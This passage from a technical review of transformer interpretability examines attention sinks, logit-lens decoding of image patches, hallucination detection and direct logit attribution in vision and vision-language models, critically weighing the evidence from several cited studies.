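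In one set of labelled photographs, 90.5% of visual sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. The sinks were therefore only modestly more likely than other tokens to be in the background.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the sinks mattered by blocking the text tokens from attending to visual sinks in every layer, a method called attention knockout. They evaluated the model on POPE, which asks whether a named object appears in a photograph. Blocking the sinks had little effect on performance, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced it significantly. The sinks' value contributions were also shorter than those of the average image token, despite their high attention weights.

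The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the random comparison. They drew a new random set of tokens in every layer, while the sinks stay in much the same places from layer to layer. If each layer has eight sinks, the random sets would block about 200 of the 576 image tokens at least once over the model's 32 layers, most of them in only one layer. It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from that difference. The small effect of blocking the sinks doesn't depend on the comparison.

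Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten newer vision-language models using questions about small details in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the target object and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image. In seven of the models, such tokens held more than 15% of the image's attention. These are their results for those seven, at the layer where sinks were strongest:

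| Model | Visual sinks' share of attention on the image | Length of visual sinks' contribution relative to head output | Length of text sink's contribution relative to head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
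| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

The text sink is the text token that receives the most attention, which is usually the first token.

The first two columns of figures have different denominators, which exaggerates the gap between them. The first gives the sinks' share of the attention on the image alone, while the second compares the sinks with the head's whole output, including the part from text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink received an average of 57% of the question's attention across the layers Zhang and colleagues examined. If the layer in the table is similar, the image tokens together received at most 43%, and the visual sinks at most 30%. The visual sinks' value vectors are clearer evidence that these tokens contribute little for the attention they receive, because in the first four models their length was less than a tenth of the median for image tokens.

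Zhang and colleagues then removed the visual sinks by editing their keys. A visual sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so it attracts attention from almost any query. They shifted each visual sink's key along that direction to a level typical of image tokens and left the queries and values unchanged. In the first four models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The target object gained no attention, but it often became the brightest spot on the map because the sinks were no longer brighter.

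So little changed partly because of where the freed attention went. As with the dog photograph, the effect of blocking some positions depends on how their values differ from those of the positions that receive the weight instead. In these models, the visual sinks' values are about as short as the text sink's and point in a similar direction, with cosines of 0.7 to 0.8, so replacing one with the other barely alters the head's output. The experiment shows that the models can do without the visual sinks while they still have a text sink, but it doesn't show what would happen if both were removed.

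Kang and colleagues treated the attention on sinks as a surplus and moved 60% of it to other image tokens. When they did this only in heads that already attended mainly to informative parts of the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. A likely reason is that their procedure takes weight from text sinks as well as visual ones, so many heads could no longer keep their output small. Zhang and colleagues moved attention only from visual sinks, and accuracy stayed flat in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B even when they did so in all heads. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

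The Gemma-4 models show that similar attention maps can accompany very different outputs. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, so a large image puts the text sink out of reach. A few image tokens then receive most of the attention on the image, but their value vectors are of ordinary length and their contributions are at least as long as the whole output. Where a contribution is longer than the output, other contributions partly cancel it. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the earlier text came within reach, the strongest image token's share of attention fell three- to fivefold. Shrinking also made the image coarser, so the drop can't be attributed to reach alone.

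They conclude that Gemma-4 reads its visual sinks. That is right about what its attention layers write, but the effect on its answers is less certain. The key edit left most of the sinks' attention in place, with the largest single share falling only from 0.15 to 0.13 in Gemma-4-12B. The drop in accuracy from 68% to 65% therefore doesn't show how the model would perform without the sinks.

Some visual sinks may also carry useful content. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sinks formed in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model does, contain important high-level information about the image. This needn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, since their sinks seem to come mainly from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image's attention in the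 first and 24% in the second. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out more generally that sinks that look alike on an attention map can result from different computations.

### What a share of the output leaves out

A contribution weight measures a position's share of what a head or layer writes, along the direction of the whole output. The model's answer may depend on a different direction. In the earlier example, the background supplied 87% of the head's addition to the "dog" logit, but its contribution weight is 0.07 and the object's is 0.93. Measuring along the answer's direction instead would correct this mismatch.

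A token's share of a head's output also depends on how large that output is. In the first four models of the table, the text sink's contribution was 38% to 66% as long as the head's output, even though its value vector is short. Part of the reason is that a head with most of its weight on a sink has a very small output, so a short vector can make up much of it. The layer-wide version of contribution weights accounts for differences between heads, but not between layers. When Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens across all layers at once, their measure still led in most cases, but by a smaller margin, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic. They suggest that later layers can matter less than earlier ones, so the same share of a layer's output may have different effects in different layers.

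Even a large share of an influential layer's output may be redundant. The low-ranked sinks in Qwen3-8B contributed only a small share but mattered a great deal.

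## What the logit lens shows at object and background positions

A contribution weight measures only how much a head adds from a position. The logit lens roughly translates the vector stored there into vocabulary tokens, which suggests what the vector represents.

### Class predictions for every patch

In a vision transformer, decoding patch $j$ after layer $\ell$ means passing its residual vector $h_j^{(\ell)}$ through the classification head:

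$$p_j^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_C\,\mathrm{LN}(h_j^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Here $W_C$ is the classification head's matrix, with one row per class.

In 2024, Joseph applied the logit lens to a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. After the last layer, the cat's patches decoded to a cat and the toilet's patches to a toilet, so the map of top classes roughly segmented the picture. This happened even though training rewards only a correct class at the CLS token and doesn't require the patches to decode sensibly. The cat's patches decoded to a dog just before block 9 and didn't decode to a cat until just before block 10. Joseph showed only a handful of images, and some labels were wrong (the centre of a green apple decoded to "bagel"), so these examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how reliably patches decode to the right object.

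Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, had already measured the effect on a larger scale. They used five images from every class of ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which annotators have marked the pixels that belong to the object. At each patch they ranked the classes by logit and scored the correct one:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

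The rank starts at 0, so a score of 1 means the correct class came first. In ViT-B/32, a base model with 32-pixel patches, 60.7% of patches scored 1 after the last layer, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. Across six other models, the figure ranged from 52% to 90%, though the model at 90% had only 100 classes.

Background patches often decoded to the object's class too. In ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 71.9% of object patches and 56.2% of background patches. Joseph's map may look tidier partly because ImageNet has a class for toilet seats but none for grass, so a grass patch has to decode to some other class.

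Background patches could decode to "dog" because attention has brought them information from the dog, or because the "dog" row of $W_C$ also responds to the places where dogs tend to appear. Vilas and colleagues tested this by removing the object's tokens from the input. The share of background patches that decoded to the object's class fell from 56.2% to 38.7%. Both explanations therefore seem to hold, and the scene alone seems to account for a good part of the decoding. The test is imperfect because the positions of the remaining tokens still trace the object's outline. Removing the background instead lowered the rate for object patches from 71.9% to 44.7%.

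Setting every attention weight between different patches to zero reduced the overall rate from 60.7% to 0.12%, which is chance. A patch apparently can't come to resemble its class without drawing on other patches, though some of the drop may be due to general damage from such a drastic change. Cutting the attention between the patches and the CLS token left the rate unchanged.

Most of these models discard the patch vectors after the last block, so a patch vector that decodes to "cat" at the last layer can't affect the prediction. The last patch vectors the CLS token can use are those entering the final block. One of the seven models instead classifies the image by averaging its final patch vectors, so they do determine the answer, but it had the lowest rate, at 52%. A model can evidently use its patches without most of them decoding to the right class.

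Vilas and colleagues compared their method with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the class from intermediate vectors. In some layers the probes decoded the class more accurately than the model's own classification head. But when the researchers removed patches in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. A gradient that estimates how much the CLS token's reading would improve if it attended more to a given patch did predict this. The comparison favours the gradient over the probe, but it doesn't show that a patch's logit lens score would do better than its probe score, since both measure only whether the class is decodable.

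### Real and hallucinated objects

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. A common explanation is that the model attends too little to the image and relies instead on what usually appears in such scenes. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation and then used the logit lens to look for another.

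Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects. They used a standard procedure called CHAIR to compare the objects the model mentioned with the labels and sort them into real and hallucinated ones. They then measured how much attention the model gave to the image as it produced each word. In layers 20 to 27, attention to the image was high for both real and hallucinated objects, with no systematic difference between them, and much lower for words that don't name objects. They found the same pattern in three other models.

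When the model wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the image positions that received the most attention to word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it wrote "cell phone" about a phone that wasn't there, the most attention went to a blurry patch of ground, which didn't decode to a phone.

Wang and colleagues used this to build a hallucination detector. For each noun with enough attention on the image, the detector decodes the three most attended image positions and compares the top words with the noun. If none is close enough in meaning, it flags the noun as a hallucination. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 78.7% of the flagged objects were hallucinated (the precision), and the detector caught 79.6% of all hallucinated objects (the recall). The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall. The last two columns show how often sentences contained a hallucinated object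 before and after a correction based on the detector.

| Model | Layers with high image attention | Detection F1 | Sentences with a hallucination, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20–27 | 0.79 | 49.8% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22–29 | 0.76 | 47.8% | 31.3% |
| Shikra-7B | 19–29 | 0.72 | 58.4% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15–28 | 0.70 | 31.4% | 24.0% |

Attended regions therefore tend to decode to the named object only when it is in the picture. But about a fifth of the hallucinated objects passed the check, because at least one attended position decoded to something close to the named object. The result also depends on how many positions the detector decodes. When it decodes only the most attended position, precision drops to 59%, because that position often fails to decode to an object that is in the picture.

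"Same attention" also needs a qualification, because the amount of attention in earlier layers probably does carry some information about hallucination, even if the amount in layers 20 to 27 doesn't. One of the rival detectors in the comparison, from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), uses only the amount of attention on the image, summed over layers 5 to 18. Its precision was 65% and its recall 72%. About a fifth of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned in the CHAIR evaluation were hallucinated, so if the detection test had a similar mix, flagging objects at random would give a precision of about 20%. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (Xie, Hua and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention, and tries to reduce hallucination based on how attention differs between layers.

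### From a decoded word to the model's answer

The logit lens results show that a model can attend strongly to positions where the named object is not decodable, so an attention map cannot be read as a map of evidence for the word. Wang and colleagues use one attention weight per position and layer, without separating the heads or decoding what each one writes, so their results don't show what the heads do with those positions. *Devils in Middle Layers* found signs of a gap between attention and contribution in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The middle layers kept attending strongly to the image, but their contributions to the correct word followed two different patterns.

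Wang and colleagues show how far decoded content and effect can diverge. They masked the patches that received the most attention in each photograph and had the model describe it again. In about two thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared from the description. They call these cases visual uncertainty and attribute them to ambiguous regions that the model misreads. In the rest, the object stayed in the description and the attention moved elsewhere, which they attribute to expectations about the scene.

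In one example, the model reported a bicycle that wasn't there. The region it attended to decoded to "truck" or "motor", yet masking that region removed the bicycle from the description, so a region can affect the answer without decoding to it. In a kitchen scene, the model reported a microwave even though the region it attended to correctly decoded to "vent". Masking that region did not remove the microwave.

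The two-to-one split is less certain than these examples. Each sentence of a description depends on the ones before it, so a hallucinated handbag may vanish only because earlier sentences differed in the second description. Masking an equal number of random patches would show how often that happens. If an object persists, that is also only indirect evidence that scene expectations produced it, since unmasked parts of the image could be responsible.

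The correction depends on whether masking removes the object. If it does, the method keeps the new description. If the object remains, the method replaces the model's prediction for that word with a mixture of logits from the model's run on the masked image and from the logit lens at the most attended image position. Masking alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 49.8% to 34.2%, the lens logits alone lowered it to 40.8%, and the combination lowered it to 26.8%. On AMBER, a second benchmark, the share of responses with any hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, and the descriptions still covered about as many of the real objects.

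The best mixture contained none of the model's own logits. *Same Attention, Different Truths* interprets this in its supplement as a sign that the original predictions held very little correct information. The result does show that the lens often returns something acceptable. But the method inserts the decoded word by force, so its success can't show that the model would otherwise have used that content. The insertions are sometimes odd. A "ventilation system" replaced the microwave, and in a photograph of a car park "two benches" became "two Hinweis signs" (*Hinweis* is German for "notice"). CHAIR also counts only the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, so a word like "lampshade" can't count as a hallucination even when it is wrong.

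A forum post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, reports a related gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a newer lens based on how small changes to a layer would affect the output. The model's internal state seemed to encode that an object was absent even when the model answered "yes" when asked whether it was there. When the question offered a choice between two objects, the answers were almost all correct. If this holds more widely, whether the model uses information that is readable from its internal state depends partly on how the question is asked.

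### When the lens finds nothing

A detector like this can wrongly report content as missing when the logit lens fails to decode it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues could decode meaningful words only in the last one or two layers, and they attribute the model's lower detection score to this. They also acknowledge that attention sinks can add noise.

The usual remedy for layers that don't share the output layer's coordinates is the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023. It adds a learned linear map and a constant for each layer:

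$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Joseph listed applying the tuned lens to image patches as an open problem. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, have since tried it on the image positions of vision-language models and found no improvement.

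The training target may be the reason. A vision-language model learns to predict text, and its training usually ignores its output at image positions, so matching that output more closely needn't produce a better description of the patch. In Krojer and colleagues' example, an image of written words, the ordinary logit lens returned "potato" at the word "couch" because it had decoded a prediction of the next word.

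LatentLens runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the vectors for their words at several layers. It then describes an image position by the stored vectors closest to it, without using the output layer. A patch of a clock tower, for example, might match "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best descriptions fitted the patch, and its judgements agreed substantially with those of human annotators. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, LatentLens made 68% of image positions interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

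Some of that gap may come from the captions, because LatentLens can return only words people have used to describe photographs, while the logit lens vocabulary includes many word fragments, punctuation marks and words from other languages. The judge also accepted descriptions of things elsewhere in the image, so an "interpretable" position doesn't necessarily describe its own patch. Even so, the results suggest that a failed logit lens reading is weak evidence of missing content. Image vectors entering the language model tended to resemble text vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, which would explain why comparing them with the output layer works poorly in early layers.

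In Wang and colleagues' study, some attended positions may therefore contain the named object in a form the lens misses. The comparison between real and hallucinated objects is still useful because the study applied the same lens to both. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions they found affect what a model does.

### Training a model to give readable patches

Another possible cause of poor readings is that the local content really has gone. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that attention mixes image and text vectors until an image position no longer represents its own patch. Their remedy is to change the model. They add a term to its training, the logit lens loss, which uses boxes that people have drawn around objects. For a word $v$, such as "cat", let $P$ be all the image positions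 and $P'$ those inside the cat's box. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} \log p(v \mid h_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} \log\bigl(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\bigr)$$

where $p(v \mid h_s)$ is the probability that the lens gives to $v$ at position $s$ in the last layer. The first sum pushes positions inside the box to decode to "cat", and the second pushes the rest away from it.

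After this training, the lens maps were much sharper. On RefCOCO, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, the map's overlap with the true object in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 71.2%, compared with 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, rose from 90.5% to 93.9%. When the model was trained only on RefCOCO, its POPE score fell from 86.8% to 86.3% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 87.9% with the extra loss. Scores on general question answering barely changed.

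The loss directly optimises for sharper maps, so they provide little evidence of how the original model represented objects. The gains on POPE are more interesting because the loss directly adjusts image vectors in the last layer, which no later layer uses, so these vectors cannot affect the model's answer. Any benefit must come from changes that the training made in earlier layers. The extra information about location could account for the gains, since the ordinary fine-tuning did not use the boxes in this way.

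The diagnosis is also doubtful. In the setup that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe, the image comes before the question and attention is causal, so the question can't affect the image vectors. Those vectors could still lose local content as image positions attend to one another. But Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors change very little between layers, and that more than half of those in Qwen2-VL-7B were interpretable with LatentLens. Qwen2-VL-7B is closely related to the model in which Esmaeilkhani and Latecki saw poor maps, so these findings suggest that much of the problem comes from the logit lens.

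### Pictures in place of class names

Another problem with vision classifiers is that the logit lens must decode every patch to one of a fixed list of classes. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) studies the vision encoder of Kandinsky 2.2 and replaces the list with that system's image generator, which can turn the encoder's output back into a picture. When the generator was given residual vectors from successive layers, its images began to resemble the input around layer 30 of 48. The outputs of single heads mostly produced pictures that were similar to one another and unrelated to the input.

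Their Diffusion Steering Lens deals with single heads by comparing two runs, one on the real image and one on random noise. If $x$ is the head's output in the real run and $x^*$ its output in the noise run, the method inserts

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

into the noise run, with $\alpha = 100$. It holds all later heads and MLPs at their noise-run outputs, so that only the head's direct effect reaches the generator. With this change, several earlier heads produced recognisable pictures of the input.

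Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by removing heads. Removing heads whose pictures looked more like the input tended to affect the encoder's output more, though removing some of them made little difference, probably because later components compensated. In another test, they pasted a flower onto photographs and removed the heads whose pictures showed a flower. This moved the encoder's output back towards the original photograph more than removing the same number of other heads at random did.

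The factor of 100 greatly exaggerates the size of a head's output, so a picture shows the output's direction, but a faint contribution can look as vivid as a strong one. Takatsuki and colleagues also warn that the steering may alter the content and that the generator can add details that aren't in the head's output. The method depicts only what a head writes, and they leave the vectors stored at individual patches to future work.

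## Attributing a head's output to source positions

Direct logit attribution measures how far a head moves the model towards a particular answer and how much each source position contributes, which a picture of what the head writes doesn't show. It divides the model's score for one answer among all the components that added to the residual stream. It uses the direction of an answer that the researcher chooses, whereas a contribution weight measures a position's share along the direction of the head's own output.

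### Dividing a logit among positions

The final vector at the answer position is a sum of updates, and each head's update is itself a sum over source positions. The logit splits in the same way:

$$\text{logit}_y = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(u_y\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} u_y\cdot m_\ell + \sum_{\ell,h}\sum_j a_j^{\ell h}\,\big(u_y\cdot p_j^{\ell h}\big)\Big) + b_y$$

- $h_0$ is the starting vector at the answer position, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ adds there.
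- $a_j^{\ell h}$ and $p_j^{\ell h}$ are the attention weight and projected value vector of position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$.
- $u_y$ is the direction of answer $y$, adjusted for the final normalisation's learned scale and its subtraction of the mean.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the final normalisation divides by.
- $b_y$ collects the constants.

Each term in the double sum, divided by $\sigma$, is the logit contribution of one position through one head. A base vision transformer has 144 heads and 197 positions, so there are 28,368 terms per class. One forward pass computes them all.

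With $\sigma$ fixed at its value from the actual run, the terms add up to the logit exactly, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing one of them, because the removal can change $\sigma$. Suppose the terms sum to 40 before the division, one head supplies 10 of this, and $\sigma$ is 5. The logit is 8, and the head contributes 2. If removing the head also lowers $\sigma$ to 4.5, the remaining 30 gives a logit of 6.67, so the logit falls by only 1.33.

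Every term has to use the same $\sigma$. Normalising each term separately would cancel its attention weight, because layer normalisation gives practically the same result for a vector and a hundredth of it. A formula in the appendix to *Summing Up the Facts* has this problem if taken literally, but the main text avoids it by treating normalisation as a scaling factor. Gema and colleagues leave $\sigma$ out. That doesn't change how heads rank at a single step of the answer, but when they average over many steps, the steps with a large final vector can count for more.

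A positive contribution to the "dog" logit also doesn't necessarily favour "dog" over other answers. If a head adds 2.0 to the "dog" logit and 1.9 to the "cat" logit, it favours "dog" over "cat" by only 0.1. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so researchers often subtract the average contribution over the vocabulary or measure the difference between the contributions to two answers.

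### CLIP by layer, head and patch

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "An image of a dog" and picks the closest. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vector into terms by layer, head and patch. They fixed the normalisation at its values from the actual run and divided the constant part equally among the terms. With the text vectors as answer directions, they could measure how much a patch adds towards any phrase, including one that describes a place or a colour.

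To test which components matter, each one's direct contribution to the image vector was replaced with its average over ImageNet's validation images, while later layers still received the original outputs. In the large model, ViT-L-14, replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1%. Also replacing the CLS token's contributions from itself lowered it to 73.9%. Little accuracy was lost when the contributions of every attention layer before the last four were replaced. Most of the information that separates classes therefore enters the image vector from the patches, through the last four attention layers. The earlier layers still matter because they compute the vectors that those four layers use.

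Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan to describe the output of each of these late heads. It starts with about 3,500 short descriptions and picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction and repeats the search. One head's top descriptions were all shapes ("A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle"), another's were mostly about numbers of things, and others' were about places. Many heads had no single theme.

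Gandelsman and colleagues reduced CLIP's reliance on backgrounds by replacing the place heads' direct contributions with averages. They picked these heads by hand, based on the heads' descriptions. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and models tend to misclassify a waterbird on land. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

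| Model | Location heads replaced | Ten random heads replaced (best of five tries) | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H-14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

The location heads clearly matter in ViT-L-14, although a lucky random choice achieved 10 of the 25 points. The intervention removed each head's contributions from all positions. It therefore shows that information about the scene was misleading the classifier, but not that these heads took it from background patches, because by the last four layers a bird patch may also contain information about the lake around it.

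Gandelsman and colleagues also summed each patch's contributions over all layers and heads to make a heat map for a class. They subtracted the average map over all classes, so a patch that contributes equally to every class scores zero. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, these maps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.7% for maps of raw attention. Including the values therefore moved the map towards the object, the opposite of what happens in the invented dog example. The maps sum over all heads, so a single head's output can still come mostly from the background.

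The result is compatible with Schaffer and colleagues' finding that CLIP's background patches usually score higher on the correct class than its object patches, though the two seem to conflict. Schaffer and colleagues decoded the vectors stored at the patches, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues measured what the patches contributed to the heads' outputs and subtracted the part common to all classes.

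Later work extended the decomposition to other image encoders. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) covers vision transformers that restrict attention to windows or grids, so the simple sum over positions doesn't apply directly. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studies versions of CLIP that use attention only to pool the final image features. These models have few heads, so each head covers several concepts, and the paper splits the contributions further by neuron.

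### Tracing contributions back to the input

A logit contribution belongs to a position in a particular layer, and by then the vector at that position may contain information from many others. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, proposed a correction for language models called ALTI-Logit. It estimates how much of each vector comes from each input token and divides the vector's logit contribution accordingly:

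$$C_s = \sum_\ell \sum_j d_j^{\ell}\, M_{js}^{\ell-1}$$

Here $d_j^\ell$ is the logit contribution of position $j$ in layer $\ell$, summed over heads, and $M_{js}^{\ell-1}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ as it enters that layer. To get these shares, the method estimates how much each position contributes to every other position in each layer, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

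In Ferrando and colleagues' example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word, "time". The input word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its share is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

In the dog photograph, the background patches contributed 0.80 to the "dog" logit. If 30% of each background patch's vector had come from the dog's patches, ALTI-Logit would credit 0.24 of that to the dog. ALTI-Logit is right to trace the contribution back to the input patches, but its shares don't take into account the direction of the part that came from each patch. The 30% that came from the dog might be the only part of the vector that raises the "dog" logit, in which case the dog should get credit for the whole 0.80.

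Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "has" and "have", where grammar determines which is right. For a verb, the deciding word is the main noun of the subject. They checked how highly each method ranked the deciding word when explaining why the model gave one option a higher probability than the other. ALTI-Logit and the simpler version without the mixing correction ranked it higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. The correction helped most when the deciding word was far from the predicted word.

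That test measures whether an explanation agrees with grammar, but the model may not have used grammar to choose the verb. If deleting the subject noun hardly changes the prediction, the model may have relied on another cue, and an explanation that ranks the noun first would then be wrong about the model. Ferrando and colleagues were aware of such cases and left out two sets of sentences where a word like "many" could also determine the verb's form.

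### Heads that write from two places

*Summing Up the Facts* applies attribution by position to prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". It divides each prompt into the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"), and adds up each head's logit contributions from each part separately. It calls a head a subject head if the head's average contribution from the subject is more than ten times that from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse is true. The rest are mixed heads.

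In the language model Pythia-2.8B, one mixed head in layer 22 processed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The head's output from the name added most to "basketball" (0.40), narrowly ahead of "football" (0.35). Its output from the relation added most to "games" (1.08), with "basketball" close behind (1.03). The total was 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games". Most of each total came from the relation, but "basketball" ranked above "games" only because of the name. An attention map would show that the head attended to both parts, but not how much each part added to each word.

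Of the ten heads with the largest contributions for each of 106 prompts, the paper classed 37% as subject heads, 33% as relation heads and 30% as mixed. The cut-off of ten is arbitrary, and the paper acknowledges that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy.

The relation tokens contributed so strongly to "basketball" partly because they already contained information about Jordan. The researchers tested for this transfer in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. One head attended only to the relation, yet it favoured "basketball" when the subject was Michael Jordan and "soccer" when it was David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head contributed much the same set of sports whoever the player was. This showed that the relation tokens had been carrying information from the name. A grass patch might carry information about a dog in the same way.

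Position-by-position attribution would have credited the relation with that head's whole contribution. It correctly identifies where the head got its vectors, but the knockout was needed to trace the source of the information in them.

### Logit-Contribution Scoring

Gema and colleagues used attribution by position to find retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long text, in a method called Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS). An earlier detector by Wu and colleagues gives a head credit when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and is also the token the model produces next. This works when the answer is a word to copy, but it fails on NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no wording with the passage and the model has to make a connection. The best head under this method scored 0.97 on a copying test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

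In the "Eiffel Tower" example, the head with an attention weight of 0.30 would rank first by attention, but it adds nothing to the answer. The other head contributes 1.3 with a weight of 0.08, so the component of its projected value along the answer direction must be about 16.

A large contribution from the passage isn't enough to identify a retrieval head, because some heads raise the answer's logit from everywhere, for instance because the answer is a common word. LOCOS therefore compares the passage with the rest of the text. Write $\phi_j$ for the logit contribution of position $j$ through the head, $R$ for the passage, $n$ for its length and $N$ for the length of the whole text. The score is

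$$S = \sum_{j \in R} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin R} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the passage. In the earlier example of a 12-token passage, the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Gema and colleagues average this score over every step at which the model produces a correct answer token, using only trials that the model answers well enough.

The score uses the answer's raw logit and doesn't compare it with the logits of other answers. A head that wrote "some person's name" from the passage could therefore score well for "Yuki" while raising the logits of other names just as much.

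To check that high-scoring heads matter, Gema and colleagues replaced each selected head's query with its average over 50 trials. They measured answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. These are the results on 800 new NoLiMa trials for Qwen3-8B, with 50 heads ablated:

| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
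| Wu and colleagues' method, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, scored on a copying test | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention weights in place of logit contributions | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating randomly chosen heads, in groups of up to 50, left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating only the top five LOCOS heads reduced it to 0.321. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought it close to zero in five of the six models tested and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

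The damage was fairly specific to retrieval, as the models could still do simple arithmetic and answer general-knowledge questions from memory. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which asks questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking an object through a story. Ablating the same heads also reduced literal copying in five of the six models, so the method isn't specific to indirect questions.

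### How much the values add

The most useful control in the table is the attention-only row, which compares the passage with the rest of the text, as LOCOS does, but uses attention weights instead of logit contributions. On Qwen3-8B, this change from the best version of Wu and colleagues' method lowers ROUGE-L from 0.292 to 0.148, about half of LOCOS's advantage over that method. Adding the values accounts for the rest.

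Including the values helped much more on some models than on others. The benefit was large on Qwen3-32B, where ablating 50 heads left ROUGE-L at 0.077 with LOCOS and 0.346 with the attention-only version. LOCOS also did better on Gemma-3-12B, while the two were similar on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

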